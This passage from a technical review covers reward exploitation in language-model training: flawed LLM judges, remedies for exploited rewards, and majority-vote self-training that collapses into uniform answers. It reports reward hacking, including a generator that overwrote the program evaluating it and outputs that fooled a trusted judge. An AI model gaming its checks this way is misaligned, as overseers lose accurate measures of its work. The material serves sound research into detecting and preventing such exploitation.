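A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics, though. The panel preferred the generator trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it compared medical answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted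 content.

Overall quality in medicine fell less with the strong judge (0.95 points) than with the weak one (2.26 points). But language models made all of these assessments, and each setting had one training run. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for including content, so a higher score there doesn't prove that the answers got better overall.

### How well the remedies work

The table compares final accuracy when the generator exploited the reward, when the researchers applied a remedy, and, where available, when a rule-based checker supplied all the rewards.

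| Remedy | Test | Exploited (%) | With remedy (%) | Rule alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a quarter of accepted answers | Twelve-digit task | 2.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Using process rewards only if all answers fail | Six mathematics benchmarks, 1.5B generator | 10.0 | 27.8 | 24.8 |
| Replacing the judge with one that writes no reasoning | AIME 2024 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| Discounting answers that resemble a known exploit internally | Programming problems | 1.2 | 12.0 | – |

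Agrawal and colleagues propose the second remedy. If a rule-based checker accepts some answers in a group and rejects others, only its verdicts count. If it rejects them all, its verdicts give GRPO no training signal, so the process reward model scores the steps instead. Restricting the process reward model to such groups matters more than how the system uses its scores. Adding this restriction to the version that had collapsed restored the average to 26.7%, while the full method without it reached only 21.7%. The gain over the rule-based checker alone was three points, and about 70% of it came from one benchmark.

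The third remedy uses xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. In the training run by Huang and colleagues, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and accuracy was still at its highest at the end. This was a single run, and the AIME test has only 30 problems.

Gupta and Joshi (last row) describe a generator that learned to overwrite the program that evaluated it. Discounting suspicious answers cut the share of attempts in which it did this from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the generator still solved few problems.

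Remedies that reduce reliance on the flawed signal can also work. For the video-editing agent, the researchers phased out the process reward early in training. Compared with rewarding only the final result, this gave a higher average score on three of the four kinds of task (0.568 versus 0.559) and almost three times the improvement over the untrained agent on the fourth. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step mostly prevented plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. The models usually kept using the phrases that guaranteed acceptance, alongside correct working.

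Most of these remedies recover what was lost to the exploited reward and add little to what a reliable rule achieves alone. Where such a rule exists, a developer should be cautious about replacing it with a more accurate but exploitable judge. Finding a judge's flaws early matters more for the many tasks that have no such rule.

Some flaws take little effort to find before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes changing the meaning of a reference answer and checking whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the acceptance is known to be false without a human judge. This method finds only the flaws that somebody thinks to test. A short trial run can also miss exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Generators took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the biases and never exploited the other two.

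During training, developers can compare the reward with an independent assessment. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers every 20 steps, and a widening gap between its grades and the reward is a sign of exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This drop in probability stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training. The signal worked in all four main runs, but it isn't guaranteed to work, since it contains no independent information about correctness.

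Using a stronger judge does not always prevent this exploitation either. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which training with a reasoning judge produced answers that also fooled the trusted judge used for evaluation and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

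## Training a model on its own judgements

A model can train on its own judgements without an answer key or a stronger judge. It writes several answers to a question, picks the ones it judges to be good, and learns to write more like those. This works only if the answers it picks are right more often than its answers overall.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of the answers that a model selects from its own output, minus the accuracy of all its answers. When the model simply accepts or rejects each answer, the accuracy of its selection is its acceptance precision. On any one question, the earlier formula for the precision ceiling then gives

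gap = acceptance precision − p = p(1 − p)J/s,

where p is the solve rate, J the Youden index and s the share of answers the model accepts. If the judge and the generator in the earlier example were the same model, with a solve rate of 20% and a precision of 52.9%, the gap would be 32.9 points. By learning to copy its accepted answers perfectly, the model would raise its accuracy on that question to 52.9%.

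If J is zero, the accepted answers are right no more often than the others, and training the model to copy them doesn't change its accuracy on average. This can easily happen when the model judges an answer using the same assumption that produced it. A model that treats 1 as a prime will approve 78 when it checks its solution, and may reject 77, which makes J negative. The judgement has to use information that a typical answer lacks, such as the result of substituting a solution back into an equation, or the fact that most other attempts gave a different answer.

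### How the gap varies by task

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models showed no gap with most methods of judging. With the most consistent method, in which the model reasons before giving a score, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. The gaps were still modest. In one comparison, three methods gave Qwen2-72B gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

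The table shows two tasks at opposite extremes, factual questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model | Facts: accuracy (%) | Facts: gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy (%) | Sudoku: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out by checking, so the answers it selects are barely more accurate than its average answer, whatever its size. A sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, but only the largest model could do the checking. The solutions it selected were right almost three times as often as its average solution. So a model has to be able to do the checking itself, even when a task is easy to check in principle.

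Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, seem to contradict the result for factual questions. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, and they kept this ability better than the ability to state the fact after further training on unrelated facts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real share prices and basketball scores.

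The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to recognise. In self-training, a model can reward itself for naming the cure only if it generates that answer first. Models can also accept outdated answers as correct. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both as true. A model that judged its own outputs this way couldn't keep obsolete answers out of its training data.

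### Why the gains level off

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of many samples was correct also fell, so the models had lost some rare correct answers. For the two smaller models, part of the gain in the first round came from learning the required answer format rather than from the quality of their judgements.

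Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with two equations. Let S be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, V its uncertainty about the answers it selects, and G = S − V. Uncertainty here is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its answers. In the simplest form of the theory, both fall at a speed proportional to the gap:

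dS/dt = −αG and dV/dt = −βG, with α greater than β.

The gap then shrinks exponentially at the rate α − β, and S falls by a total of α/(α − β) times the initial gap. If the selected answers never improve (β = 0), S falls by the initial gap. If the model's ordinary answers improve three times as fast as its selected ones, S falls by 1.5 times the initial gap.

Measurements on several models followed such curves. But the curves plot uncertainty, so a model growing more confident in wrong answers could produce the same shape.

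### Majority vote as the reward

The most common self-generated reward in mathematics comes from a vote among the model's own answers, without asking the model for a verdict. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label. Training uses 32 of the 64 solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. GRPO then updates the model, and the next vote uses the updated model. The vote adds information about how often each answer occurs, which no single solution provides.

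Suppose a weak model answers the primes question 20 times, and its wrong answers are widely scattered.

| Final answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 77 (correct) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 other totals | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The majority label is wrong, but 15 of the 20 rewards (75%) are right, because most of the wrong answers don't match that label and are correctly marked wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers varied widely, with the most common making up just 16.6% of its output.

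Zuo and colleagues use the 92% to explain why training works despite bad labels, but the model was right only 12.9% of the time before training, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time. In the example, the vote rejects both correct answers and accepts three of the 18 wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.17. GRPO gives the answers of 78 an advantage of +2.38, while the correct answers of 77 get −0.42, the same as the 15 other wrong answers. Training on this question would therefore push the model towards 78, even though 75% of the rewards are right.

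Majority voting is a perfect verifier (J = 1) when the majority answer is right, but J is negative when a correct answer exists and loses the vote. The result of training depends on how many questions fall into each group and how far what the model learns from one question carries over to others. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal framework for predicting when majority-vote labels are reliable.

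The gains can be very large. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions without their answers, which raised its score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Single answers from the trained Qwen model were right more often than the original model's majority vote, so it had learned to do more than reproduce that vote.

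Some of this improvement probably has little to do with detecting errors. The Qwen model's earlier exposure to MATH-500 may explain part of it, as it may explain part of the gains from random rewards. Learning to finish responses within the token limit may also have helped a lot. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response of the 1.5-billion-parameter version shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

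### When agreement replaces correctness

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared training on majority-vote rewards with training on rewards based on true answers, using three training sets. On two of them, both methods reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy under majority voting rose, then began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned a perfect reward because all the answers agreed. The collapse is an extreme case of a model exploiting an error in its reward, and it can happen without a flawed separate judge.

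He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such training can't correct a mistaken majority. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a factor greater than 1 and no more than e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, its share approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with a related reward based on its confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or vice versa, on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

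On the DAPO problems, He and colleagues found that a small Qwen model at first matched one trained on true answers. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the reward kept rising even though the share of correct rewards dropped from roughly 80% to 48% in about 260 steps.

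Average accuracy can hide the early damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models presumably became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

Collapse is much less likely when the model trains on a small set of questions. He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps on question sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 128 questions or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 questions, it moved about half as far from its starting point (measured by KL divergence) as with 512. This makes the method safer for adapting a model to a particular test than for general training.

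One of these small experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that accurate verdicts cause the gains. He and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the majority was almost always wrong. After the first hundred steps, none of the labels was correct, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. They suggest that greater confidence carries over to other questions, where the model's first choice is right more often. Better formatting could also explain the improvement, as could whatever lets some Qwen models improve with random rewards. Whatever the cause, a rise in accuracy after self-training doesn't show that the model judged its answers well.

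Other self-generated rewards also collapse. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra word lowers the total, and rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition. Training worked better for He and colleagues when the model had to check its own work. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model judged whether each of its own expressions worked. The accuracy of its rewards dipped at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of an instruction-tuned version rose from above 60% to above 80%, but the base model succeeded with only one of two prompts for the check.

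Voting by exact match doesn't work for translation or summaries, because no two answers are identical. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small separate program to measure how similar a model's answers are in meaning, then trains the model to prefer the most typical answer to the least typical. On German-to-English translation, this raised the scores of all six models tested by 0.5 to 3.8 points on a standard scale. Training the models on their own ratings of their answers lowered the scores of three of the six, one of them from 16.1 to 3.5. Small models evidently judge their own translations poorly, but their answers as a group still contain a useful signal.

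### Errors that survive every round

Even a good judge misses some errors, and training on its judgements does not correct them. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge detects 30 of these errors. If training corrects all 30, the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The judge accepts all ten remaining errors, so its false acceptance rate has risen from 25% to 100% even though the judge has not changed, and further rounds produce no corrections. If the accepted answers are also used as training examples, they reinforce the ten errors.

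Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied this in cascades, where a cheap model (the student) answers every question and a stronger model replaces the answers that a verifier rejects. The student then trains on the replacements. In a simulation with a simple classifier, they compared this loop with one in which the student also trained on the accepted answers. The table shows averages over 20 runs of eight rounds each.

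| Training data | Student's error (%) | Error after checking (%) | Error the verifier reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 33.4 | 4.8 |
| Corrections only | 30.4 | 24.9 | 4.6 |
| Corrections and accepted answers | 35.6 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| Corrections from a perfect verifier | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training on accepted answers lowered performance by almost five points. Both loops still did better than no training, because some of what the student learned from corrections also fixed errors that the verifier couldn't detect. The share of errors that went undetected rose from 76% to 82% with corrections only, and to 83% with accepted answers as well. The simulation contains a fixed region in which the verifier approves everything, which makes some undetected errors almost inevitable. It therefore shows how the process works, but not how large the effect is in language models.

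Rajput and colleagues couldn't reproduce the process with real models, because the loop made their students worse. With a 7-billion-parameter student on GSM8K, the error rate after checking ranged from 14% to 32%, compared with about 13% for an untrained student. Fine-tuning on only the hardest, rejected cases seems to have disrupted the way the student wrote its answers. The verifier's own estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% throughout, so anyone monitoring the system only through the verifier would have missed the problem. The gap between the estimated and actual error rates comes from a single training run, but it is too wide to be an accident.

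### Adding a little outside checking

To be useful in majority-vote training, an outside check mainly has to stop a wrong majority from earning the reward, which it can do without finding the right answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) does this with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each question, the system tries to prove only the answer that wins the model's vote. If the proof succeeds, the solutions that reached this answer earn the reward. Otherwise, the system discards the majority label and uses a substitute reward that averages zero across the group. A wrong majority that would have produced a negative J then usually does little harm.

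Gupta and Joshi give the check's precision as 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it approves is wrong. Lean itself is reliable, but it proves a formal statement, and the question can be mistranslated into that statement.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker check. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the solution's final answer. Solutions that pass get extra votes. In the primes example, 78 beats 77 by three votes to two. If one of the solutions ending in 77 passes and a pass is worth five votes, 77 wins by six to three.

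| Reward | Precision of the check (%) | Test | Result (%) | Compared with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by Python checks | 25–39 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 20.8 | 15.8 (plain vote) |
| Vote weighted by Python checks | 25–39 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 73.0 (plain vote) |
| Vote weighted by Python checks | 25–39 | Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 17.1 | 13.3 (plain vote) |
| Lean proof of the majority answer | 84.5 | Average of nine benchmarks | 35.40 | 35.56 (true answers) |

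The weighted vote beat the plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but many of the differences were no larger than the variation between evaluations. Gains tended to be larger on AIME, where the plain majority vote was wrong on 73% of questions, than on MATH-500, where that vote was wrong on 26%.

A check can help even when most of the answers it approves are wrong. Its precision depends on how often the generator is right. If the generator is right 10% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of only 33%, but its approval still raises the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of 4.5. The correct solutions also reach the same answer, while many of the wrongly approved ones reach different answers, so the extra votes accumulate on the correct one.

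Gupta and Joshi report that using the same check as a hard filter, which discards every solution that fails, made results worse. This is probably because the filter discards every correct solution that the check fails to approve, so the answer is chosen from the few solutions left, most of which are wrong. When the check is used to weight solutions instead, those that fail it still count towards the final answer.

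Which problems get outside information also matters. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately but not when they chose them at random. Similarly, in a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing a random 40% of answers lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%, because most audits checked answers that the verifier had already judged correctly. Using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but real judges share too many mistakes for a developer to count on that result.

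DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs, and He and colleagues cite it as a case of successful self-verification. It checks the verifier's reasons as well as its verdicts. The verifier reads a proof and lists the errors it finds, and a second check tests whether those errors are real. Without the second check, a verifier that rejected the solution ending in 78 because "19 is not a prime" would earn full credit for a correct verdict, and the generator could learn to avoid a correct step. The second check is also a model's judgement. It can catch errors that the verifier invents, but not real errors that the verifier never lists.
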